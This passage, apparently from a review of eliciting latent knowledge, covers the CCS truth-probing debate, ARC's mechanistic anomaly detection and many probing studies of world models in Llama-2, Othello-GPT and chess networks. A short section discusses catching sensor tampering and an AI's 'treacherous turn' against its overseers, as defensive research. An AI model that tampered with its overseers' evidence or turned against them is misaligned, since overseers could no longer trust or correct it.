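Even so, Christiano thought it more likely than not that truth would be simpler to decode, at least for some time past human level. It seemed to him that something "kind of crazy" would have to happen for all of Burns's approaches to fail. Burns put the odds at 75–80% and guessed that Christiano put them at about 60%. He asked Christiano where the analogy between truth and sentiment failed.

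They also disagreed about how much the CCS results showed. Christiano wasn't surprised that a method could match the model's own answers, because a model probably has a clean feature for something close to what it is about to output. He thought the informative result was any improvement on those answers. He read the results as showing that CCS closed about half the accuracy gap between asking the model directly and using a probe trained on labels. In the paper's averages, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap (4.0 of 16.5 points), and it closed half only on T5. Christiano said that even half would seem a negative result if the labelled probe gave the model's honest answers. But he found the comparison hard to interpret, because labels probably also teach a probe what the task is.

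Burns had expected to need labels to find such a feature, so he was surprised to match the model's answers without them. He also pointed out that CCS doesn't strictly need truth to be a direction. In preliminary experiments, a small nonlinear probe seemed to do about as well as a linear one, though less reliably.

Burns guessed that he and Christiano were only 15 to 20 percentage points apart on how future models would represent truth. They differed more in what they chose to work on. Burns wanted to improve his method by experiment. Christiano called his focus on failures a "subtle methodological decision", and accepted that it made sense for others to deal with failures if they came up. The ELK report had already said that researchers' optimism came partly from the hope that ELK would be easy in practice and that ontology mismatch would never really arise. Simple directions inside language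 models support that hope but don't provide the worst-case guarantee that ARC wanted.

### From answering questions to spotting anomalies

By November 2022, the month before the CCS paper, the Alignment Research Center had changed its approach. Christiano described the new one in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch tampering by checking whether the model makes its prediction for the usual reason. Nobody has to define "diamond" in the predictor's terms, so the method might avoid much of the translation problem.

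Suppose the predictor assigns a 90% chance to each of two cameras showing a diamond on a given day. If the cameras' pictures were independent, the chance of both showing one would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, but the predictor puts it at 90%. To explain the extra 9 points, researchers would look for the part of the predictor's computation that produces this agreement. On the days that people trust, the cameras agree because the same diamond is in front of both. If an intruder later feeds both cameras the same fake picture, the agreement has a different cause that the earlier explanation doesn't cover, so the system raises an alarm.

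The Alignment Research Center described this as searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output. It worked through a small example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The task was to identify gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid.

A strict proof of why a large network behaves as it does would probably be unmanageable, so ARC looks for heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate that initially treats quantities as independent, as in the 81% above, and is revised when someone finds a connection between them. ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* set out the problem of making such arguments precise and began work on it.

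An unusual reason can be harmless. For example, the predictor might expect a diamond on both cameras because staff have moved it to a new pedestal. Filan (2023) discussed this difficulty of connecting anomalies with bad behaviour in an interview with Mark Xu, one of the ELK report's three writers. He described the hope that strange events inside a network will be a warning sign of a treacherous turn, in which an AI that has behaved well turns against its overseers.

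### ARC's programme by 2026

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an October 2024 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists most of the approaches in the ELK report as ones ARC no longer pursued. ARC was still searching for explanations. In 2022 it had argued that this was a modest aim by the standards of research on network internals, because if nobody can find explanations at all, the whole field has a problem. It also thought that a formal definition of an explanation would make finding one a well-posed search problem.

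ARC chose to test explanations on two tasks, anomaly detection and estimating how often a model will do something very rare. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. An explanation of how the network produces its outputs might give a usable estimate without anyone having to observe the disaster first. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on joint work by current and former ARC researchers, methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling.

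Some doubts about the programme concern how to score an explanation. A good scoring rule would have to determine when to list facts one by one and when to replace them with a general principle. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a defender of the agenda answered that one could raise the same objection to ordinary training. A network doesn't have room to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and although it isn't obvious in advance how training would determine when to compress such facts into a theory, it manages to do so. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because training has a clear measure of success in how well the network predicts its data, and explanations had no agreed measure.

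The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate some quantity, an algorithm that exploits the structure behind that quantity can estimate it at least as well. For example, sampling estimates a network's average output over random inputs by running the network on many of them and averaging the results. A "mechanistic" algorithm would instead use the weights to calculate how the distribution of possible inputs changes from layer to layer. If it matched sampling's accuracy with the same amount of computation, that could be a measurable sign that it had captured how the network works.

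To study this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned from language models to simpler networks with random weights. It has since developed fairly general estimation methods that compete with sampling on problems it can write as averages of random products. One ARC researcher said conceptual and theoretical progress was faster in 2025 than in any year since they first interned there in 2022. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's own view, the principle produced a supply of concrete technical problems over about 15 months, and work on them clarified the overall plan. Much of what ARC now treats as central doesn't appear in the 2024 overview.

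These are insiders' judgments of progress on mathematical problems. A network with random weights has no learned world model to translate, but the larger aim is still to explain trained networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director planned to spend six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and using them to detect and address misalignment, and called this "an ambitious bet".

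## The view that decoding places and dates does not show a model of the world

ARC assumed that a capable model understands the world and worried about how to translate that understanding. Other critics doubt that probing experiments found any such understanding, and much of that argument concerns one result. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to draw a recognisable world map from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, drew a blurrier version of the same map from fixed vectors, without running a language model.

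### A map and a timeline from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names and titles, each with a known location or date. They ran every name through the model and recorded the activation at its last token. Because a latitude or a year is a number rather than a yes or no, their probe was a regression, which predicts the number as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Training chose the weights *W* that minimise

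‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

where *A* holds the activations, one row per name, and *Y* holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidents of the training examples. Statisticians call this ridge regression.

They scored the probes on names that the probes hadn't seen, using

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

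A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| What the probe predicts | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
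| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. A small nonlinear network was barely more accurate than the weighted sum, which suggests that the model represents these properties linearly. Asking for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

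Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Some of these neurons tracked location or date, although nobody had trained them on coordinates. In one experiment, the researchers set a "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B to a series of fixed values while the model completed a sentence giving the year a song, film or book was written. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off a "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting the climate classification of tropical towns, and switching off another made it less likely to write "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in".

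In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They didn't claim that a map and a timeline make up a full world model, which would also have to represent how things change and what causes what. They conjectured that a full model might build on these ingredients, but did not show it.

### Early objections and an early reply

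Soon after the study appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. People often mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, so a system that tracks which words occur together will place the two cities near each other. Researchers had been extracting rough geography from text with simpler methods since at least 2009. Marcus also concluded that nobody should expect trustworthy behaviour from systems that have correlations instead of a structured model that people can query.

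His collaborator Ernie Davis proposed a test based on the published map, which puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. The test was to ask the model how far one of those cities is from a city that the map places correctly. Davis bet that the answer wouldn't reflect the misplaced position, which he would take as evidence that the model doesn't use the map.

The result of this test would be hard to interpret, because the dots on the map are the probe's predictions. If the model gave the right distance, the probe might have misread a position the model had right. Davis also objected that the map's longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees without joining up at the ends, but the researchers chose that scale when they trained the probe. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) instead trained probes to minimise distance over a globe's surface,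 and got a map from the language model GPT-Neo on which individual countries are easier to recognise.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether spatial information affects what a model does. They altered the activations for a city's name until the probe placed the city closer to its true location. The model then got better at predicting the city's country, and the opposite change made it worse. These results counter the objection that the model doesn't use the decoded information. They are weaker evidence that the model has a map, because a model can name a city's country without knowing where the country is.

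### A probe can supply the geography itself

Gurnee and Tegmark had raised this problem themselves. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with one yes/no feature per country. A probe could then compute

latitude = 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) + …

and score well. It would give Lille and Marseille the same latitude, although they are about 7 degrees apart. The model would contain a list of countries, and the probe would have learned from its training labels where each country lies.

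To check this, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. The error for each place was the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of the probes' training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error. They took these results as only weak evidence that the model represents space itself, since it might instead have features for regions that cross national borders.

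### The same probes on word statistics

Barenholtz tested the sceptical explanation more directly, using static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur near which others. They don't process context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". He took three published sets, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, with 300 numbers per word, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. He then trained the same kind of probe on the 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, keeping the original split between training and test names.

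The static vectors reached an *R*² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.88–0.91 and 0.79–0.84 for the Llama-2 models. The language models were clearly better, but averages of word vectors accounted for about half of the variation.

To see where this information comes from, Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose vectors resemble those of place names in a given part of the world. For eastern places, these words included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising"; for western places, words connected with American universities; and for southern places, "dengue" and "mozambican". A weighted sum of many such associations can approximate a coordinate, although none of these words gives one by itself.

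An averaged vector also can't distinguish between places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. These vectors covered 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On the covered items, the results were:

| Representation | *R*², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | *R*², year of death | Median error, figures |
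|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (a smaller language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Article vectors close most of the gap in *R*². They match Pythia on coordinates and come within the margin of error of Llama-2-7B on year of death. However, their median error on places is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. They also have an advantage, because someone has already identified which place or person each name refers to, whereas a language model has to work this out. Barenholtz therefore calls them an existence proof that, once the right entity is known, fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance.

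### Sorting by country and ordering within it

A predictor can get a high *R*² without distinguishing between places in the same country. Barenholtz calculated the score for a predictor that is given only each place's country and always outputs that country's average position. It reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than Llama-2-7B. A predictor given only the century of each person's death reaches 1.00 after rounding, because the deaths are spread over nearly 2,800 years. On these two lists, then, *R*² mostly measures how well a representation sorts names into countries and centuries, and that sorting accounts for most of the language models' advantage.

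The language models' advantage over GloVe is smaller for ordering places within a country. The correlation between predicted and true latitude within countries was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. No representation ordered people within a century with a correlation above 0.14. A map or timeline should support both kinds of ordering.

Some evidence counts against this view, including one of Barenholtz's own results. He removed everything from Llama-2-7B's activations that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with true latitude, compared with 0.35 for the original probe. The activations therefore contain more local geography than the original probe extracted. This makes sense, because a probe trained on the whole world gains little accuracy from ordering places within a country.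 When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46.

He also left out the lists where knowing the country or century helps least. Llama-2-7B's probe scored 0.80 on places within the United States and 0.79 on release dates, all between 1950 and 2020. Associations with particular states and decades might explain those scores too, but testing this would require running the same comparison on those lists.

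In a harder test, Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, and every representation did worse than guessing the average position. On dates, the language models generalised somewhat better than the static vectors. When he left out a block of death years, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors he tested scored below zero.

Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. He compares only what probes can decode, so his results don't cover behaviour or interventions such as the one on the time neuron. The largest model he probed has 7 billion parameters. He also regards static embeddings as a lower bound on what word associations can support, because averaging them ignores word order and each word has one vector for all its meanings.

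### Which baseline answers which doubt

Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every decoding result next to the score of static embeddings on the same items, and say how large the model's advantage is and whether it is a finer version of the same sorting or a different kind of structure. The baseline needs no access to the model, and it can expose weaknesses in other safeguards. For example, researchers tried to separate emotions from emotion words by having a model write stories that never name the emotion. Averaged word vectors still picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of such stories, about five to six times chance.

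*World Modeling in Transformers*, a 2026 paper on a network that represents Manhattan's street intersections, compares the trained network with an untrained one. The coordinates of unseen intersections can be decoded from the trained network with an *R*² of 0.988. A network of the same design with random weights gives 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Training raised the score a great deal, but the untrained network already reached about half of the trained network's score.

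Control tasks address a different doubt, that the probe has memorised its answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small nonlinear probe got 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the nonlinear probe learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its high score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

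*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique of this design, objects that real labels depend on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy there is memorisation. The control would also do little to settle the dispute over maps. Each place name in the test set is new to the probe, and a random label for a new name can't be predicted, so even a probe that reads only word associations would score much better on the real labels than on the random ones.

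### Conditions for calling something a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out what an internal representation would need, beyond beating all these baselines, to be treated as a belief. The paper is about representations of truth, with which a model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in deciding what to write. It proposes four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

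Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions the model ought to be able to answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because on well-settled questions a reading that tracked some other property, such as "true and easy to verify online", would be just as accurate. Coherence requires the readings to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work on sentences joined by "and". But many things other than belief are coherent, including what most people in some group think.

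Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, nobody could trust a probe on subjects it wasn't trained on. The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is hard to test, because what someone does with a belief depends on their aims. An honest speaker and a liar both do better with accurate beliefs but say different things.

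They think a system trained to predict words could have beliefs. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people came to track the truth about some things because that helped them reproduce. A network could likewise come to track truth because that helps it predict words, as Burns also expected.

These conditions apply to the map only by analogy, because a coordinate isn't a judgment that some sentence is true. The map is fairly accurate and fairly uniform. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one kind of place out of the probe's training data, the error on it for Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, where chance is 0.5. The neuron and city experiments are some evidence that the model uses the map. Coherence would require the decoded positions to agree with the model's own answers about distances and directions, which is close to what Davis wanted to test.

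### How word statistics can contain a map

The sceptical argument contrasts a map with statistics about words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that contrast. Word-embedding methods measure how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict, roughly

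score(*i*, *j*) = log( *P*(*i* and *j* together) / (*P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*)) )

and choose vectors whose dot products (the same multiply-and-add step as in a linear probe) approximate these scores. The researchers found that for months, years and places, the score depends mainly on how far apart the two are in time or space.

The names of the four seasons make a simple example. Let each have a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors reproduce every score, up to rounding:

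- spring (0.71, 0.71, 0)
- summer (0.71, 0, 0.71)
- autumn (0.71, −0.71, 0)
- winter (0.71, 0, −0.71)

The first number is always the same, and the other two go around a circle in calendar order, so the method has recovered the cycle of the year from word counts.

For longer sequences, the vectors contain waves of increasing frequency, and a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a coordinate. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points, the squared error shrinks in proportion to *r*^(−1/*D*), where *r* is the number of components used and *D* is the number of dimensions, so halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. They found the predicted patterns in word embeddings and inside large language models. If models do encode coordinates in waves like these, a weighted sum fitted to four continents may not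 work on the fifth, so failing the continent test isn't strong evidence that a model has no map.

They also deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from Wikipedia's statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" occur more often with "December" than with "August". Time of year affects so much of the vocabulary that it can be recovered from the vectors without direct evidence about the months. On this account, Barenholtz's result is expected. It shows that part of the map is already in the text, but not whether a language model uses the map.

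*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a case in which learning the statistics leads to a map. Small transformers learned to predict the moves (left, right, up, down) of a walker that has to reach a fixed endpoint on a grid in 20 steps. The best forecast of the rest of the walk depends only on the walker's position and the time left. A linear probe could recover that position early in the network, and later stages turned it into probabilities for the next move. Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted equally well without such a separate stage, so good prediction doesn't guarantee an explicit map even in a world this small.

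### Tests that would separate a map from associations

A language model can rely more on a representation even when a probe decodes it no better than before. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, count something as a world model only if it is both decodable and causally involved in the model's predictions. They assigned a fruit to each point on a grid, showed language models the fruits visited on a random walk, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Adding solved examples from other grids improved the answers, but a probe recovered the grid about equally well with or without them. Erasing the grid information from the activations harmed the answers more when the examples were included, so the models were relying on that information more.

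A convincing test of whether a model uses a map would change a city's position in the activations and check whether several answers change together, such as the city's distance from other cities, its time zone and its neighbours. Existing experiments are narrower. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for objects in described scenes, pushing activations along a decoded spatial direction made a model name the corresponding direction 74.3% of the time. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that patching spatial information changed models' answers, but that the information was fragile, faded quickly and differed from task to task.

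Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location differs from what their names and the words that usually appear near them would suggest. For example, a prompt could say that a museum ships the Mona Lisa from Paris to Tokyo. The painting's static vector would still indicate Paris. If the decoded location changed to Tokyo, and editing it changed the model's answers about the local time and language, word associations fixed in advance couldn't explain the result. Eliciting latent knowledge requires readings that track the current situation in this way, because a thief who takes the diamond from the vault changes its location without changing anything people have written about it.

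## Do game-playing networks use the boards that probes find?

Researchers can change a city's location in a language model's activations and check which answers change, but this test is hard to run because nobody can list everything that should change. In a board game, the rules determine what should change. Researchers know the position after every move, so they can grade a probe square by square, edit the position inside the network, and work out exactly which moves should become legal.

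### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore alter squares far from the new disc, and a disc may change colour many times.

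In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. (This is a different Li from the one in the beaker experiments.) Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid, that the discs have two colours, or what the rules are. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 games by human players.

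The top prediction of the random-games version was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that open at C4, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. A small non-linear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. Such a probe might have computed the board itself from a record of the moves, but its error never fell below 25.4% on the untrained network, so the low error evidently came mostly from the network's training.

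To find out whether the network uses this board, the researchers edited the board. They chose one disc, say a white one on F6, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe read it as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back the old colour from unedited activations. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. In the paper's first version, editing cut the average number of errors from 2.23 to 0.22.

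Li and colleagues also tested boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors on those boards fell from 1.76 to 0.18. A network that only matched move lists to likely replies would have no basis for predicting moves on these boards, because no list of moves leads to them. This is much stronger evidence that a network uses what a probe finds than anyone has for the map of cities.

### One square in two codings

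The linear probes' failure suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. The next year, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

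Suppose one number in the activation, *a*, is +1 when the disc on square D3 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Another number, *t*, is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is.

| Player to move | Disc on D3 | *t* | *a* | Owner | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | mine | black |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | theirs | black |
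| Black | White | +1 | −1 | theirs | white |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | mine | white |

A probe for "mine" only has to read *a*. A probe for "black" needs the product *a* × *t*, which is +1 when the disc is black and −1 when it is white. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum,

*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*t* + *b*

and this would have to be positive in both rows with a black disc and negative in both rows with a white one. Adding up the two black rows gives 2*b*, because the other terms cancel, so *b* would have to be positive. The two white rows also add up to 2*b*, so *b* would have to be negative. No linear probe can get all four rows right. A small non-linear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspected that the original one had learned to do just that.

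If every disc on a board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's. Representing discs as "mine" and "theirs" therefore suits the task, because the network needs only one set of rules for both players.

With the new labels, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a linear probe to 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe on colours. Editing became simpler too. To change the owner of a disc, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation at each layer:

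*x*(edited) = *x* + *α* × (direction for "mine" on that square)

On 1,000 test positions, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 they reported for the older, step-by-step method. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

As with maps and dates, a probe's raw accuracy means little without a baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a predictor without any access to the network. It used only facts such as who last played on a square and how long ago, and ignored every change of colour since. It got about 80% of squares right under either coding. Garg's linear colour probe fell below that baseline, at 74.5%, while the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was well above it, at 98.6%.

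Other networks and other rules give similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. In MetaOthello, Chawla and colleagues trained small transformers on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. The networks mostly shared one representation of the board across variants, and editing that representation in one variant worked almost as well with another variant's probes as with its own.

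### What Nanda concluded

Nanda was mainly interested in how networks represent things. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside networks, and his "best guess" had been that networks use "decomposable, linear representations". By "decomposable" he meant that a network can vary one feature without changing the others. The original Othello result seemed to be a counterexample. If it had held up, he would have been "notably more pessimistic" about reverse-engineering networks at all.

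Nanda treated the episode as a test that the linear view could have failed. He reports that Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original paper's authors, had expected a truly non-linear one. Nanda called the outcome "moderate evidence" for linear representations in general. He also took it as a sign that networks are understandable once people find the right way to look at them, and was pleasantly surprised by how well simple probes worked.

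He was more reserved about world models, and headed one part of his write-up "This is not about world models". He had already believed that next-token prediction could produce a world model, and thought the original paper had shown this convincingly. But he thought researchers would have to study large language models to learn whether they form world models in practice. He guessed that they sometimes do, when a world model improves predictions enough to justify the capacity it uses. That capacity is considerable in Othello-GPT, where two directions for each of 64 squares take up 128 of the 512 dimensions in an activation.

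The correction matters for alignment because it supports Burns's hope that what a network knows has a simple form. But it also shows how easily people can miss that form by choosing the wrong concepts. "Black" and "white" seemed the obvious labels, and the researchers had perfect data for every square, yet their linear probes still failed to recover the board. Nanda got the clue by noticing neurons that were active on every other move. Someone looking for a fact that nobody can check would have no accuracy score from which to learn that a better coding exists.

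### Chess, and a guess about the players

Nanda and his co-authors had used the network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether networks trained on human games would also learn to represent the board. He trained transformers to predict the text of 16 million games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. A linear probe on the 16-layer network correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

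In the editing test, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were usually attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also blurred the network's record of neighbouring pawns, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

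The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which the board doesn't show. A probe could tell games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The skill estimate affected how the network played. When games began with 20 random moves, it beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish 16.7% of the time. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised that to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the same change raised its win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

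Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts the moves poor players would make. If so, the network could play better than it did, and its output reflected an estimate of the players' skill. This would be a small, concrete example of the gap ELK is concerned with, between what a model can compute and what it predicts a person would produce.

### A board built from local rules

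Finding a board inside a network doesn't explain how the network computes it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier research as a two-step account, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Both steps could rely on compact, general rules like those a programmer would write, but researchers who analyzed Othello-GPT's internals in 2024 found that its computation was messier.

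When a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It doesn't do this for any other squares on the board. The push is wrong when the disc on B4 or C4 is really "mine", and the network then corrects those squares only in later layers.

The second step looked similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect some group of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because some moves, such as corners, are rarely legal early in a game. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

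The design of transformers may be part of the reason. A person or a program would update the board after each move, starting from the previous board. Othello-GPT has eight layers for a game of about 60 moves, so it can't go through the moves one at a time. It must compute the board at every point in the game in parallel, and using many local rules may be a sensible way to do that. A board computed this way can still be accurate and guide the network's moves. But the rules have to cover every situation separately, so success in common positions is weaker evidence of success in rare ones than it would be for a general algorithm.

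The network also sometimes gets its moves right before its internal board is fully correct. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the full board was first correct with the layer at which the predicted moves were. From about the middle of a game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and most empty squares are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked in late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network has several ways of finding a legal move. An overseer who watched only the board could therefore miss part of what produced the answer, even though the board affects it.

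### Do different routes lead to the same state?

A network that keeps track of a position should treat it the same way however the players reached it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into two tests. The compression test takes two sequences that end in the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that end in different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible from one but not from the other.

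"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect-4 to explain why counting legal moves isn't enough. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal. It would fail the distinction test completely, because it is as likely to pick a full column as any other.

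Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The researchers trained transformers on lists of turns such as "north" and "east", along with the start and destination. They generated the lists in three ways: as shortest routes, as shortest routes with varying traffic, and as random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
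|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on both of the new tests. The random-walk model comes closest. A probe can read the current intersection from it almost every time, but the model fails to treat identical situations alike in about half the cases. The street map that researchers drew from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions. A correct map with random errors added at the same rate was much cleaner, so occasional errors don't fully explain the faults.

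The scores depend partly on a threshold. A model "accepts" a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1%, so a turn at 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another counts as a difference. But the weaknesses also appeared without a threshold. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes completed a valid route only 8% of the time, down from 99%. The model trained on random walks was unaffected at that rate, and still succeeded 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of the turns.

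Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly and failed to group together most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. Forced detours had almost no effect on the random-game network but made the championship network fail immediately. The two networks had looked similar on the older checks, legal moves and probe accuracy.

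The most famous example of a learned world model passes a demanding test of coherence, but only when trained on random play. Random games reach strange positions as readily as ordinary ones, so the network has to learn rules that hold everywhere, whereas skilled players avoid most possible positions. The amount of data may also matter. Karvonen attributed the poor results on human games to the small championship dataset, and his chess networks learned from about 120 times as many games.

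### Larger language models on the same game

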